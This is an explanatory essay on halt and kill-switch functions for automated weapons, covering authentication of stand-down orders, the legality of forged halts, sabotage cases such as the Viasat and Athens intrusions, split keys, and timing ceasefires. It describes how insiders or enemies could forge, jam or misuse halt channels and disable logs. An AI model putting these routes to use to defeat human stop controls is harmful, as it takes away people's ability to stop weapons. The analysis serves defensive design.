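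A second channel should use different equipment and frequencies, such as a satellite link alongside an ordinary radio, so that one jammer is less likely to block both. It also needs authentication as strong as the first channel's, because an enemy will forge orders on an unprotected emergency backup rather than on the main channel.

A drone can respond to a doubtful halt order by pausing briefly. If the order arrives garbled, the drone could hold fire for two minutes while the station sends it again, then carry on if the link is working and no valid order has arrived. After a valid halt, a person should have to reactivate an offensive weapon. That rule cannot apply to unverified orders, because an enemy could then take the drone out of the battle with a single forged message followed by jamming.

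An enemy could send a new forgery every two minutes. Allowing only one unverified pause every half hour would limit the lost time to about 7%. But even one pause could let a convoy cross a bridge. Air defence weapons should not pause for unverified orders at all.

The pause also gives an officer who may have been deceived time to check with an independent source.

In challenge and reply, the weapon answers a halt order with a random number, and the station must send back a result calculated from that number and the secret key. Each number is new, so replaying a recording of an earlier exchange won't work, and the weapon does not need an accurate clock. But the exchange takes three messages instead of one. If each message has a 70% chance of getting through jamming, the full exchange succeeds only 34% of the time (0.7³). The weapon also has to transmit, which can reveal its position.

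An officer who receives a surprising order can use the same method by calling the supposed sender back on a number the officer already has. Calling back might have exposed the fake summons that the Iranian commanders received, unless Israel also controlled the line they used.

Radio jamming cannot block a stop switch, key or cable on the weapon itself. These controls suit ships' guns and sentry guns, which usually have people nearby, but are no use for a drone in the air. An enemy soldier who reaches the gun can also use them to stop it. A lock would prevent that, but the crew would then need to find its key in an emergency.

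For drones, the best combination is probably a signed and time-stamped stop order sent over two different links, with the drone pausing briefly if a message is doubtful. As a backup, the drone's authorization should expire after a set time, because jamming cannot extend it.

### Is a forged stand-down lawful?

International law gives halt channels little protection. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, which are deceptions that break no other rule of war, and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* (2019), the US Army and Marine Corps manual on the law of war, adds false messages, electronic warfare and the use of enemy codes and passwords. It permits the use of codes and passwords because armies should expect this and guard against it. British manuals also list the use of the enemy's words of command. Corona was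 a lawful ruse by these standards.

The same article of the protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with intent to betray that trust. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots commits perfidy. The American definition covers killing and wounding but not capture.

The US manual separately prohibits pretending, for military advantage, that hostilities have stopped. A 1956 US Army manual gave an example close to a forged halt order, calling it treacherous to broadcast falsely to the enemy that the two sides had agreed to an armistice.

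The status of a forged message therefore depends largely on what it claims:

| Forged message | Likely legal status |
|---|---|
| "Stand down", using the enemy's own codes | Lawful ruse |
| "Both sides have agreed a ceasefire", followed by an attack | Prohibited, and perfidy if the attack kills or wounds |
| "We surrender", followed by an attack | Prohibited, and perfidy if the attack kills or wounds |
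| A fake video of the enemy's president ordering surrender | Probably a lawful ruse |

Soldiers who surrender because of a fake video have the same legal protection as any other soldiers who surrender, so killing them would be a war crime. Drones have no such protection, and an enemy may destroy them after tricking them into landing.

It is less clear whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a legal analysis from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, describes a hypothetical case in which hackers pose as a medical provider to a commander's insulin pump and kill him with an overdose, without deceiving any person. Some experts think that deceiving a computer is enough for perfidy, while others think that a human must be deceived.

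In another CCDCOE example, hackers swap the symbols for the two armies on a tracking system, so pilots suspend an attack on the real enemy. CCDCOE concludes that this is not perfidy, because the law of war does not protect soldiers from fire by their own side. The swap might still be an improper use of the enemy's emblems, if symbols on a screen count as emblems.

A plain forged stand-down sent to a drone is therefore not perfidy on either view, because it makes no claim about legal protection. The disagreement matters if a drone holds fire when it receives a recognised signal of surrender or truce. If perfidy requires a deceived human, an enemy could fake that signal and kill the soldiers relying on the drone without committing perfidy, though the attack might still break the rules on truces. The broader view seems better because the people who programmed the drone to respect the signal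 trusted the enemy to use it honestly, and armies will stop building such drones if the law does not protect that trust.

Jamming is generally lawful too, even when it blocks a halt order. The US manual says that an attacker weighing the harm to civilians need not count the risk from the defender's jamming, although the defender should take feasible precautions against that risk. An army might cite this rule to blame the enemy when its jammed drones hit refugees. That would be a poor excuse if the army expected jamming and still set its drones to continue without contact.

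Armies should also keep their ordinary halt codes separate from any signal that announces a truce. An enemy may lawfully forge a halt code but not a truce signal, and if a drone treats both alike, no one could show afterwards which one had stopped it.

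## Sabotage through built-in halt functions

Someone who works at the station that sends halt orders, or who has broken into it, can send real ones, while an outsider has to forge them. Critics of built-in halt functions therefore argue that an enemy or a traitor will eventually use any means a military has of disabling its own force.

### Kill switches for exported weapons

The insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, along with three army divisions' worth of American equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. It used its new weapons to take the Mosul Dam from outgunned Kurdish defenders, and the United States began bombing equipment it had supplied. Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2014) proposed in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that heavy weapons should carry a remote kill switch.

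In his Scientific American essay, Zittrain considered who might hold the switch. The simplest choice was the army that received the weapons, which would have let Iraq's government disable the tanks ISIS paraded. If the supplier kept the switch, many buyers would go elsewhere. The UN Security Council could also hold it, but a veto would usually prevent its use.

Zittrain also suggested giving each tank an expiring authorization, with coded renewals sent routinely unless the tank had been stolen. In a summary on Slashdot, *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, he mentioned a renewal about every six months. In a Popular Science interview, *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, he argued that an expiry date is less useful to a hacker than an off-switch, because a hacker could at most keep the weapon running past its date.

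An enemy could disable the tanks by destroying the renewal codes, even though stealing the codes would only help him keep the tanks running. A six-month expiry may also be too slow to stop captured tanks from being used. ISIS took the Mosul Dam about two months after it took Mosul, so the tanks might still have been working. An automated force that is attacking the wrong people has to stop within minutes, which requires either a very short authorization or an explicit halt order, and both are more useful to a saboteur than a six-month expiry.

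### Objections from engineers and buyers

Six years earlier, Bruce Schneier (2008) wrote in *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch* that remote control over other people's devices requires "a nearly flawless hierarchical system of authority". Someone has to decide who may disable a device, who may override that decision, and who may override the override. Schneier thought this was comparatively easy in closed systems such as military hardware. An exported tank is less closed, because both the supplier and the buyer have a claim to control it.

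Readers commenting on Schneier's blog post about the proposal, *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), were harsher. One predicted that an enemy would eventually hack the contractor or bribe or blackmail somebody with access, and that the army's own troops would remove the switches after the first surprise shutdown. Another asked what would power an expiry clock once somebody took the battery out.

A later design for AI chips avoids the battery problem. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny circuits across each chip. Each circuit blocks an essential operation unless it has recently received permission, and it starts without permission whenever the power comes on. Taking out the battery therefore locks the chip, and anyone removing the switch has to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Nobody has yet shown that this works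 in a weapon, where a crew might replace the whole computer.

In 2011, when NATO countries were considering whether to arm Libya's rebels, a Swedish defence researcher said it was "incredibly risky" to fit the missiles with kill switches, because an enemy who captured one could study its design. De Luce (2011), in *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage*, adds that few manufacturers wanted to put such a weak point in their products.

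Buyers worry even about kill switches that may not exist. China's internet regulator summoned the American chip maker NVIDIA in 2025 over a claim that its AI chips could be shut down remotely, as Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. NVIDIA denied the claim in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and called such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", but it is not a neutral source because it wants to keep its foreign customers. The Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point now advertises its drones and missiles as free of kill switches. Its *Most Western weaponry comes with a hidden catch* (2026) offers no evidence for the claim in the title, and counts any dependence on a supplier's updates or encryption keys as a kill switch.

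### The attack on Viasat's modems

The best evidence that an intruder can turn an owner's commands against its own equipment comes from the first hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 24 February 2022 tens of thousands of modems dropped off KA-SAT, a satellite internet network belonging to the American company Viasat. Slowik (2024), in *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident & Implications for Distributed Communication Environments*, reconstructs the attack:

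1. Around midnight, an intruder logged in remotely to a control centre in Turin, possibly with a stolen but valid password.
2. The intruder reached servers that recorded which modems were active, and another that could send files to them.
3. Over the next three to four hours, the intruder used these systems to send the modems a destructive program.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes the final step as "legitimate, targeted management commands", which overwrote data the modems needed to connect. Most of the losses came within about 45 minutes. A separate flood of malicious traffic hit the network at the same time, and Slowik suspects a different team launched it. The United States and others blamed the Russian government for the whole attack.

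Most of the active Ukrainian modems on that part of the network stopped working. Slowik cites reports of serious communication losses in the Ukrainian military, but it is unclear how much they affected the fighting. More than 5,000 wind turbines in central Europe also lost their remote connection but kept turning, because they defaulted to running automatically.

A factory reset could in principle restore every modem, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was often quicker. A drone unit that had to wait for new parts after a false halt might miss the whole battle.

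The modems that failed were on a consumer section of the network, which a subsidiary of the satellite's previous owner ran under contract. The attack did not reach the government customers whom Viasat managed directly. In the magazine Aerospace America, Valentino quotes security researcher Ruben Santamarta as saying that nobody should be able to compromise an entire network from one point of access. Another expert warned that every extra control makes it harder for legitimate staff to keep the service running.

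### The Athens wiretaps

Intruders took over a wiretapping function that Vodafone Greece had never ordered. A routine upgrade in early 2003 had added software for lawful wiretaps to the company's telephone exchanges, which were made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Vodafone had not bought the program that would normally process police requests and keep a record of them. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, describes how the intruders exploited this.

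In August 2004 intruders installed about 6,500 lines of their own code in three exchanges, and later in a fourth. The code activated the wiretap function directly and sent copies of calls to a set of prepaid phones. It also hid itself from lists of running programs. The intruders tapped more than 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and the ministers of defence and foreign affairs.

Nobody noticed until January 2005, when the intruders updated their code and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. Ericsson investigated and found the code in March. Vodafone removed it at once, which probably warned the intruders and gave them time to disappear.

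Nobody has established who the perpetrators were. Many people in Athens had the necessary skills, because a Greek contractor had written software for these exchanges for 15 years. Inside help would have made the work much easier, but Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of an insider.

According to Spinellis in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, the computer scientist Matt Blaze took the case as evidence that built-in wiretap functions invite abuse. The security researcher Steven Bellovin agreed in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), but put equal weight on the missing logs and procedures.

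An intrusion like the one in Athens could be even harder to catch in time if its aim were sabotage. A saboteur with access to a halt function has to stay hidden only until the day of the attack, rather than for as long as an eavesdropper wants to listen.

### The alleged switch in Syria's radar

Syria's radar gave no warning when Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor there on 6 September 2007. Bloggers speculated that the radar contained commercial chips with a hidden back door, and that somebody had sent a code to switch them off. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) reported this speculation and an anonymous contractor's claim that a European company had built a kill switch into chips used in French military equipment. Adee could not confirm the contractor's claim.

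Nobody has published evidence of a switch in the Syrian radar, and there are other explanations. CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)* describes an electronic attack and a missile strike on a radar site near the Turkish border, and reports that Israel may have fed false data into the air defence network through its antennas. ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target*, published that autumn, concluded that the exact mix of methods was unknown.

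The rumour may have been useful even if it was false. The Swedish researcher told De Luce that if there was no switch, it made sense for Israel to spread the story that one existed. An army that suspects its own radar may waste months looking for a fault or stop trusting equipment that works.

### What insiders can do

Someone with a password can misuse a built-in halt function without the skill of the Athens intruders. In 2010 police in Austin, Texas, accused a 20-year-old of using a former colleague's password to disable more than 100 cars after a dealership dismissed him. The dealership had fitted the cars with remote immobilisers for use against customers who fell behind on their payments (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*).

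The dealership had closed the man's own account. But the colleague's login gave him access to all 1,100 cars, and he allegedly worked through the list alphabetically, according to a Wired article that Schneier (2010) quotes in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*.

People who maintain equipment can also build their own halt functions. A software developer in the United States planted code that would lock every user out of his employer's network if the company ever disabled his account, Fox News reports. The company had reduced his responsibilities after he had worked there for years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* reports a four-year prison sentence and losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Removing a disloyal technician from an automated force could likewise trigger the sabotage it was meant to prevent.

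A technician could disconnect the halt receiver on selected drones, and nobody would notice until a commander tried to stop them.

Loyal people can also be coerced into misusing a halt function, for example by threats to their families. One remedy is a duress code, which looks valid to the person making the threat but raises an alarm instead of halting anything. However, if a frightened officer entered the duress code by mistake during a real emergency, the halt would fail.

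A selective halt is more useful than a total one to a faction planning a coup. Suppose four drone units guard a capital and the commander of one joins a plot. If he obtains a master key, he can halt the three loyal units and keep his own running. He can then change the codes so that the government cannot reactivate the loyal units. He might also disable his own unit's halt receivers beforehand so that nobody can halt it.

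The same danger arises in proposals for an emergency stop to AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how to protect such an off-switch from "illegitimate power grabs".

### One key or four

If a single secret key can halt a whole force, and an enemy or plotter has a 2% chance of obtaining it in a given year, the force has a 2% chance of losing all its units that year.

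Now suppose the army divides the force into four equal parts with a separate key for each, and each key has an independent 2% chance of theft. The expected loss is the same as before:

4 × 0.02 × ¼ = 2% of the force.

But an enemy now needs all four keys to stop everything, and the chance of that is

0.02⁴ = 0.00000016, or 0.000016%.

Dividing the army into four parts makes small losses more frequent. The chance of losing at least one part rises to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. The division is still worthwhile if the other three parts can cover for the missing one.

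The calculation depends on the four thefts being independent. If one administrator looks after all four keys, an enemy can get them all by bribing that person. Suppose the chance of a successful bribe is 0.5%, and each key also faces an independent risk that keeps its total chance of theft at 2%.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Chance of losing at least a quarter | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
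| One key | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Four independent keys | 2% | 7.8% | 0.000016% |
| Four keys, one administrator | 2% | 6.4% | 0.5% |

The shared administrator makes a total loss about 31,000 times as likely as with independent keys. Even if the chance of bribing the administrator were only 1 in 100,000, a total loss would still be about 60 times as likely. The tiny probability calculated for independent keys is therefore useful mostly as a reason to look for whatever the keys have in common.

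A shared supplier has the same effect if its key devices all contain the same flaw. The four Greek exchanges were the same make, so the intruders could use the same method in each. An army could buy from different suppliers, but it would then have to maintain and test several systems.

Separate keys also make a legitimate halt less reliable. If each key holder independently has a 95% chance of responding in time, a single key stops the whole force 95% of the time. With four keys, the chance that every part stops is only 81% (0.95⁴). Giving one officer copies of all four keys would solve this but bring back the single point of failure.

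An attacker could also destroy the keys, which would permanently stop chips that need regular permission to run. Petrie therefore recommends storing backups in several places. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, but requiring several people to cooperate before anyone can use a key reduces that danger.

### Would a force be safer without a halt function?

The critics are right about the long run, because a 2% chance each year that somebody steals the key adds up to about a 33% chance of at least one theft in 20 years (1 − 0.98²⁰). The army can replace a key once it discovers the theft, but a competent spy would keep the theft secret until the key was most useful.

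The risk of sabotage is not enough reason for the army to leave out the halt function. Viasat's modems had no kill switch, and the intruder disabled them through ordinary maintenance functions. An automated force also needs software updates, and anyone who can change a weapon's software can stop the weapon or do something worse with it. Without a halt function, an intruder could still sabotage weapons this way, and the commander would lose their own means of stopping a malfunction.

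The critics' argument is much stronger against commands that do permanent damage. Someone who stole the ability to send halt orders could destroy a fleet if those orders can erase the drones' software, but not if they can only pause the drones. An army could therefore leave permanent commands out of the ordinary halt channel, though it then couldn't wipe a captured drone remotely. Zittrain's captured tanks are a harder case, because pausing them would be useless if the new owner could lift the pause.

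### What each defence costs

| Defence | Effect on sabotage | Effect on a genuine halt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | One theft stops only one part | Every key must work to stop everything |
| Limit on scope | One order does less damage | A widespread fault needs many orders |
| Limit on speed | Somebody may notice before the whole force stops | A large force stops slowly |
| Delay before large halts | Other officers can cancel a false order | Attacks continue during the delay |
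| Local override | Crews can restart after a false halt | Disloyal crews can ignore a real one |
| Drills | Crews recognise sabotage and recover sooner | Improves it, unless crews start treating real halts as drills |
| Logs | Investigators can trace the order | Almost none |

Limiting how fast units can be halted, or delaying the halt, does the most harm when a halt is needed. Suppose a faulty update makes 40 units attack the wrong targets, and each unit attacks every 10 seconds. If the system can halt only one unit every 30 seconds, the last one stops after almost 20 minutes, and the force makes 2,340 attacks in the meantime. A ten-minute delay before a simultaneous halt would allow 2,400 attacks.

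Offensive weapons should pause as soon as a halt is ordered. A ten-minute delay makes more sense for air defence and for any command that does permanent damage, because a false order could be disastrous in those cases. During the delay, the system would alert the other key holders, and any two of them could cancel the order. Requiring two makes it harder for a single plotter to cancel a genuine halt.

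A local override is the best protection against a stolen key, because the crew can restart the weapon without waiting for headquarters. It is also the defence most likely to make the halt useless, because a plotter's units can use it to override the government's halt order. Limiting the override to air defence reduces this problem, since a battery that can only shoot down missiles is little help in seizing a parliament. Attack drone units would still need an outside safety officer's agreement to restart.

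Drills should include recovery as well as stopping. The Texas dealership at first mistook the sabotage for a system failure, and the trouble stopped only after it reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). An army could disable a few units without warning and measure how long their crews take to recognise a false halt, change the keys and restart.

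An intruder will try to switch off the logs. In Athens, the intruders could disable both the exchange's activity log and the alarm that should have reported that the log was off by adding six spaces to an ordinary command. Vodafone kept those logs for only five days, and it later lost other records during an upgrade. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest a separate monitoring computer with its own software. For a halt function, that computer should belong to an organisation that has none of the halt keys, so that an insider who misuses a key cannot also erase the record.

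## Carrying out a ceasefire with automated forces

A ceasefire requires both sides to halt at about the same time. If one army stops alone, the enemy can shoot at it without being shot at, so each side wants to be sure that the other will stop too.

### The Two Generals problem

A puzzle from computer science shows why messages alone cannot provide this certainty. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a version that Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals are camped on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him.

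General A sends a messenger to General B to propose an attack at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. But B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and the exchange never ends.

More messages don't help. Suppose some number of messages is just enough. The general who sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it got lost. Because the generals only attack together, the other would attack too, so the last message was unnecessary. Repeating the argument brings the number down to zero, but with no messages the generals have no plan.

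The same proof applies if the generals are coordinating a ceasefire instead of an attack. It holds even when every message gets through, because the generals cannot rule out that one was lost. Halpern and Moses also show that no exchange of messages can guarantee even that one general acts and the other eventually follows.

Armies manage ceasefires anyway, partly because they accept a high probability, rather than certainty, that a message will arrive. If each message has a 70% chance of arriving and headquarters sends it ten times, the chance that all ten fail is about 6 in a million (0.3¹⁰), provided the failures are independent. Negotiators can also meet in one room, where each watches the other sign and knows that the other is watching. This creates what Halpern and Moses call common knowledge, in which both know of the agreement, both know that both know, and so on without end. The two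 governments can then be certain of the agreement, but their forces in the field still have to be told.

### Why a fixed hour helps

If a ceasefire is set for a fixed hour, such as 11 o'clock, units on opposite sides can stop together without exchanging messages, as long as every unit already has the order and a working clock. When the hour comes, everyone with a working clock knows the time and knows that everyone else with one does too.

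The clock does not deliver the order, though. Halpern and Moses give the earliest time at which sender and receiver can both rely on a message:

send time + longest delivery time + largest difference between clocks.

Suppose headquarters sends an order at 6:00, delivery takes at most three hours, and the clocks at headquarters and the receiving force differ by at most a minute. Both can then act on the order when their own clocks show 9:01. If the order might never arrive, setting a later time makes delivery before then more likely but not certain.

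An enemy normally has a reason to jam halt orders, but once both sides have agreed to stop, each benefits if the other's orders get through. They could agree to stop jamming each other's halt channels as soon as they sign. An army may hesitate to do this if the same jammers protect it from attack drones until the ceasefire begins.

### Choosing the hour

Weapons add to the delay. A drone launched before the order arrived may still be in the air, and a drone out of contact may keep attacking until its permission expires. The last possible attack by each group of weapons therefore comes at:

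- **If an order can reach the group:** signing time + delivery time + flight time
- **If no order can reach it:** signing time + remaining permission

The slowest group on either side determines the earliest workable hour. Suppose delegates sign at 6:00 and both headquarters immediately stop renewing permissions.

| Group | Delay | Last possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drones in radio contact | 5 minutes for the order, 1 minute to break off | 6:06 |
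| Guns that only a courier can reach | 3 hours for the courier, 2 minutes for shells in the air | 9:02 |
| Long-range drones without a receiver | 20 minutes to reach the launch site, up to 6 hours of flight | 12:20 |
| Sea drones out of contact | Up to 8 hours of remaining permission | 14:00 |

Allowing a minute for clock differences, the ceasefire could start at 14:01 at the earliest. Planners might choose 15:00 to allow for faulty timers. If the sea drones' permission lasted only two hours, the ceasefire could start at 12:21. If the long-range drones could also receive a recall, it could start at 9:03, so making both weapons easier to stop would end the fighting about five hours sooner.

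During the final talks, a government could save time by grounding the weapons that take longest to stand down. But it would give up some of its bargaining power, and the talks might fail.

### What the law requires

The Hague Regulations of 1907 contain the basic rules on armistices:

- **Article 36:** An armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement. If it has no fixed length, either side may resume fighting at any time after giving the agreed warning.
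- **Article 37:** An armistice may be general, or it may be local and cover only certain forces within a fixed radius.
- **Article 38:** The parties must notify the authorities and the troops officially and in good time. Fighting stops immediately after notification or on the date fixed.
- **Article 39:** The terms settle what contact the parties may have with local inhabitants, and what contact the inhabitants of the two sides may have with each other.
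- **Article 40:** A serious violation by one party lets the other denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once.
- **Article 41:** If private persons break the armistice on their own initiative, the injured party may only demand their punishment and, if necessary, compensation.

A drone that attacks because it missed the halt order fits neither of the last two articles well. It is not a private person, and nobody can punish it. But its attack is weak evidence that its government wants to resume the war. The same is true of violations by private persons, which is presumably why Article 41 treats them more leniently. A ceasefire agreement could fill this gap by requiring compensation for malfunctions that the owner reports promptly, and reserving Article 40 for attacks that somebody ordered or made no effort to prevent.

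Article 36 also creates a danger for automated forces. The 1918 armistice with Germany initially lasted 36 days, and the parties renewed it four times before the peace treaty. If drones were programmed to resume attacks when a truce expired, a lost renewal message could restart the war. Weapons should therefore stay off after a truce ends until someone with restart authority reactivates them.

### The last morning of the First World War

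Delegates agreed to the armistice at about 5:10 a.m. on 11 November 1918, and it took effect at 11:00 so that the news could reach the troops. Nearly 11,000 soldiers on all sides were killed or wounded or went missing that day, according to *The war that did not end at 11am on 11 November* (2018), an article on the British government's history blog.

Slow messages explain only part of this. In an article for HistoryNet, the historian Joseph Persico writes that the headquarters of General John Pershing, the American commander, told subordinates that the fighting would end at 11:00 but not what to do until then. Some generals stopped attacking. William Haan refused a request to straighten his front line because he did not want to lose men to make the map neater. William Wright instead sent a brigade to capture the town of Stenay, partly for its bathing facilities, and his division suffered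 365 casualties.

A messenger reached another American brigade at 10:44. Its commander ordered "absolutely no let-up until 11:00", and one of his soldiers, Henry Gunther, ran towards a German machine-gun position. The gunners had already stopped shooting, and they waved him back. When he kept coming, they fired, and he died at 10:59.

A congressional subcommittee later investigated the losses. Pershing's chief of operations conceded that an order to stop as soon as possible would not have endangered American forces, but still thought it would have been wrong. The draft report found "needless slaughter", but the chairman removed that finding under pressure from colleagues.

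The problem would have been worse with an automated force. If its orders gave only the hour, it would have attacked at full strength until one second before 11:00, and an automatic gun would not have tried to wave Gunther back. The halt order should therefore also cover the time before the ceasefire. A sensible rule would be for each unit to stop attacking when it receives the order but keep defending itself until the hour. Some units would stop attacking before their opponents did, but they could still shoot at anyone who attacked them.

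The news took much longer to reach East Africa. On 10 November, the British General Staff asked its force there for the fastest way to get a message to the German commander, Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck, whose scattered troops had evaded capture for four years. The two sides fought again on 12 November, before he heard of the armistice. He formally surrendered on 25 November.

### Japan's surrender in 1945

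Japan's leaders had to stop forces spread across China, South-East Asia and the Pacific. In an order that President Truman approved in advance, their headquarters told commanders to "cease hostilities at once", lay down their arms and stay where they were (Truman, in *Directive by President Truman to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers*). The Japanese government warned the Allies that the ceasefire order would need six days to take effect in China, eight in Bougainville and 12 in New Guinea, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. The government also sent members of the imperial family to the fronts to make sure commanders obeyed.

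The warning is a useful model for automated forces. Each side could give the other a list of its own weapons that it cannot contact, with the area each one covers and the time its permission or fuel runs out. An attack by a listed weapon would then look like a known fault instead of a betrayal. But the enemy could also use the list to locate those weapons, so a government may want to hand it over only after signing the ceasefire, or give it to a neutral monitor.

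At 1 a.m. on 15 August, the day of the emperor's surrender broadcast, Major Kenji Hatanaka began a coup to stop the surrender and occupied the imperial palace with other officers, according to Pacific Wrecks' *Today in World War II Pacific History*. The coup collapsed within hours. Plotters trying to block a ceasefire by a centrally controlled drone force might need to seize only the station that sends halt orders.

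The two sides also had no secret codes in common. *Surrender on the air* reports that on 15 August General Douglas MacArthur sent the Japanese government an uncoded message about arranging the ceasefire. Enemies who want to authenticate truce messages have to exchange keys beforehand.

American carrier aircraft were already flying to Tokyo when the order to stop reached the fleet that morning. One wave attacked, but commanders recalled the next before it reached its targets. In Burma, Allied fighters attacked Japanese troops surrounding a guerrilla force, even though the Allied commander had already ordered a ceasefire (Papers Past, *Orders in Burma*). Another report in Papers Past describes Soviet troops in Manchuria hunting Japanese soldiers who had refused to surrender or had lost touch with their headquarters.

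Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974 because he thought the leaflets announcing Japan's surrender were a trick. He gave up only when his former commanding officer flew there and read him the order to stop in person. Onoda was right to distrust unverified messages, since enemies do forge them, but his strict standard of proof kept him fighting for 29 years after the surrender. A drone that accepts orders from only one headquarters could also keep fighting if the war destroys that headquarters, so its owners should decide in advance who else can stop it.

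### Mines after an armistice

An armistice stops people from laying mines but does not disarm those already in place. The 1918 terms gave Germany 48 hours to reveal the mines and delayed-action charges in the territory it left. At sea, Britain and the United States had laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway, and they did not finish clearing the barrier until the autumn of 1919.

The ceasefire in the Korean armistice of 1953 took effect 12 hours after the signing. The armistice ordered both sides to withdraw their troops from a zone four kilometres wide within 72 hours and to remove its minefields afterwards, but large numbers of mines are still in and around the zone more than 70 years later.

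The timetable for a ceasefire cannot depend on clearing every mine. Self-deactivating mines shorten the period of danger, but some will fail to deactivate, so the parties also have to exchange maps of where mines were laid. Automated minelayers could record the exact position of each mine, which would make these maps more accurate than those that soldiers drew by hand under fire. The parties also need to map and share the locations of drones that have landed with live warheads, because anyone who assumes that the ceasefire switched them off will think they are harmless.

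### Obedience, records and surrender

An automated force would avoid much of what went wrong in 1918, when some commanders kept attacking to advance their careers or capture one more town before the war ended. Drones have no such motives, and all units that receive the order could stop within the same second.

Automated weapons would also keep better records. Each weapon could store the time, position and camera image of every attack, which would help investigators decide whether a shot came before or after the ceasefire began. The owner could edit the records afterwards, so monitors should receive a digital fingerprint of each entry as the weapon makes it, which is a short code calculated from the entry that no longer matches if the entry is changed. The monitors could then detect changes without seeing secret data during the fighting.

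Surrender is harder for an automated force to handle. The Hague Regulations prohibit killing an enemy who has laid down his arms and surrendered. Additional Protocol I also protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to fight, as long as they do not attack or try to escape.

Iraqi soldiers surrendered to an American reconnaissance drone that flew over their island in 1991, and Ukraine has published instructions for Russian soldiers who want to surrender to a drone. In these cases a person watched the video and understood what the soldiers meant. A weapon that homes in on radar signals cannot detect a white flag. Even a camera with good software may not recognise surrender by a wounded man who cannot raise his arms, or by a tank crew who have turned their gun backwards.

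If the software recognised 95% of surrenders and 200 soldiers surrendered, ten would remain targets. Loosening its criteria for surrender would protect more of them but would also let armed soldiers escape attack by briefly raising their hands.

The two sides could agree on a surrender signal that machines recognise easily, such as a radio beacon or a marked route on which no weapon may attack. This would help soldiers who know about the signal, but the ordinary duty not to attack anyone who is surrendering would still apply, because soldiers who have never heard of it have the same right to surrender. Where whole units are likely to surrender, it would be safer to switch off anti-personnel weapons before the ceasefire begins.

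### How one violation can become twenty

Automatic return fire may be the greatest threat to a ceasefire. Suppose each violation triggers R further violations on average. One initial violation leads to R replies, which lead to R² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1.

| Replies per violation (R) | Expected total |
|---|---|
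| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

In the earlier example of 500 drones that each accept a halt order 99% of the time, an average of five keep fighting. If each makes one attack after the ceasefire begins, the expected total is 25 attacks at R = 0.8 and 100 at R = 0.95. A small reduction in R therefore prevents many attacks when R is close to 1.

The faster automated forces reply to violations, the less time people have to intervene. If each violation provokes an average of 1.2 more (R = 1.2), a single violation leads to an expected total of about 32 after ten rounds of replies. Machines that reply within 10 seconds would reach that total in under two minutes. If each reply needed half an hour for approval, reaching it would take five hours, and the two governments would have time to talk.

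One restrained army may be enough to prevent escalation. Suppose army A answers each violation with an average of 1.2 of its own, and army B answers with an average of only 0.5. Each pair of replies then multiplies the number of violations by 0.6 (1.2 × 0.5), so the violations die out even though A replies with more than it receives. If B commits the first violation, the expected total is (1 + 1.2)/(1 − 0.6) = 5.5 violations.

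The values of R here are invented. Public counts of violations rarely separate first attacks from replies, so R would be hard to estimate for a real truce. The model also assigns all violations the same weight, although a strike on a school provokes far more anger than a shell in an empty field.

### Truces in Ukraine and the Middle East

Recent truces in Ukraine suggest that governments can stop long-range drones more easily than drones at the front. During a 30-hour Easter truce in April 2025, President Zelensky accused Russia of nearly 3,000 violations, and Russia accused Ukraine of more than 900 drone attacks. But Zelensky noted that there were no air-raid alerts on Easter Sunday. A plausible explanation is that long-range drones take off from a limited number of sites under central command, while thousands of separate crews fly the small drones used at the front.

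Ukraine and Russia both again reported fighting along the front during a US-mediated truce from 9 to 11 May 2026 (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026, *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire*).

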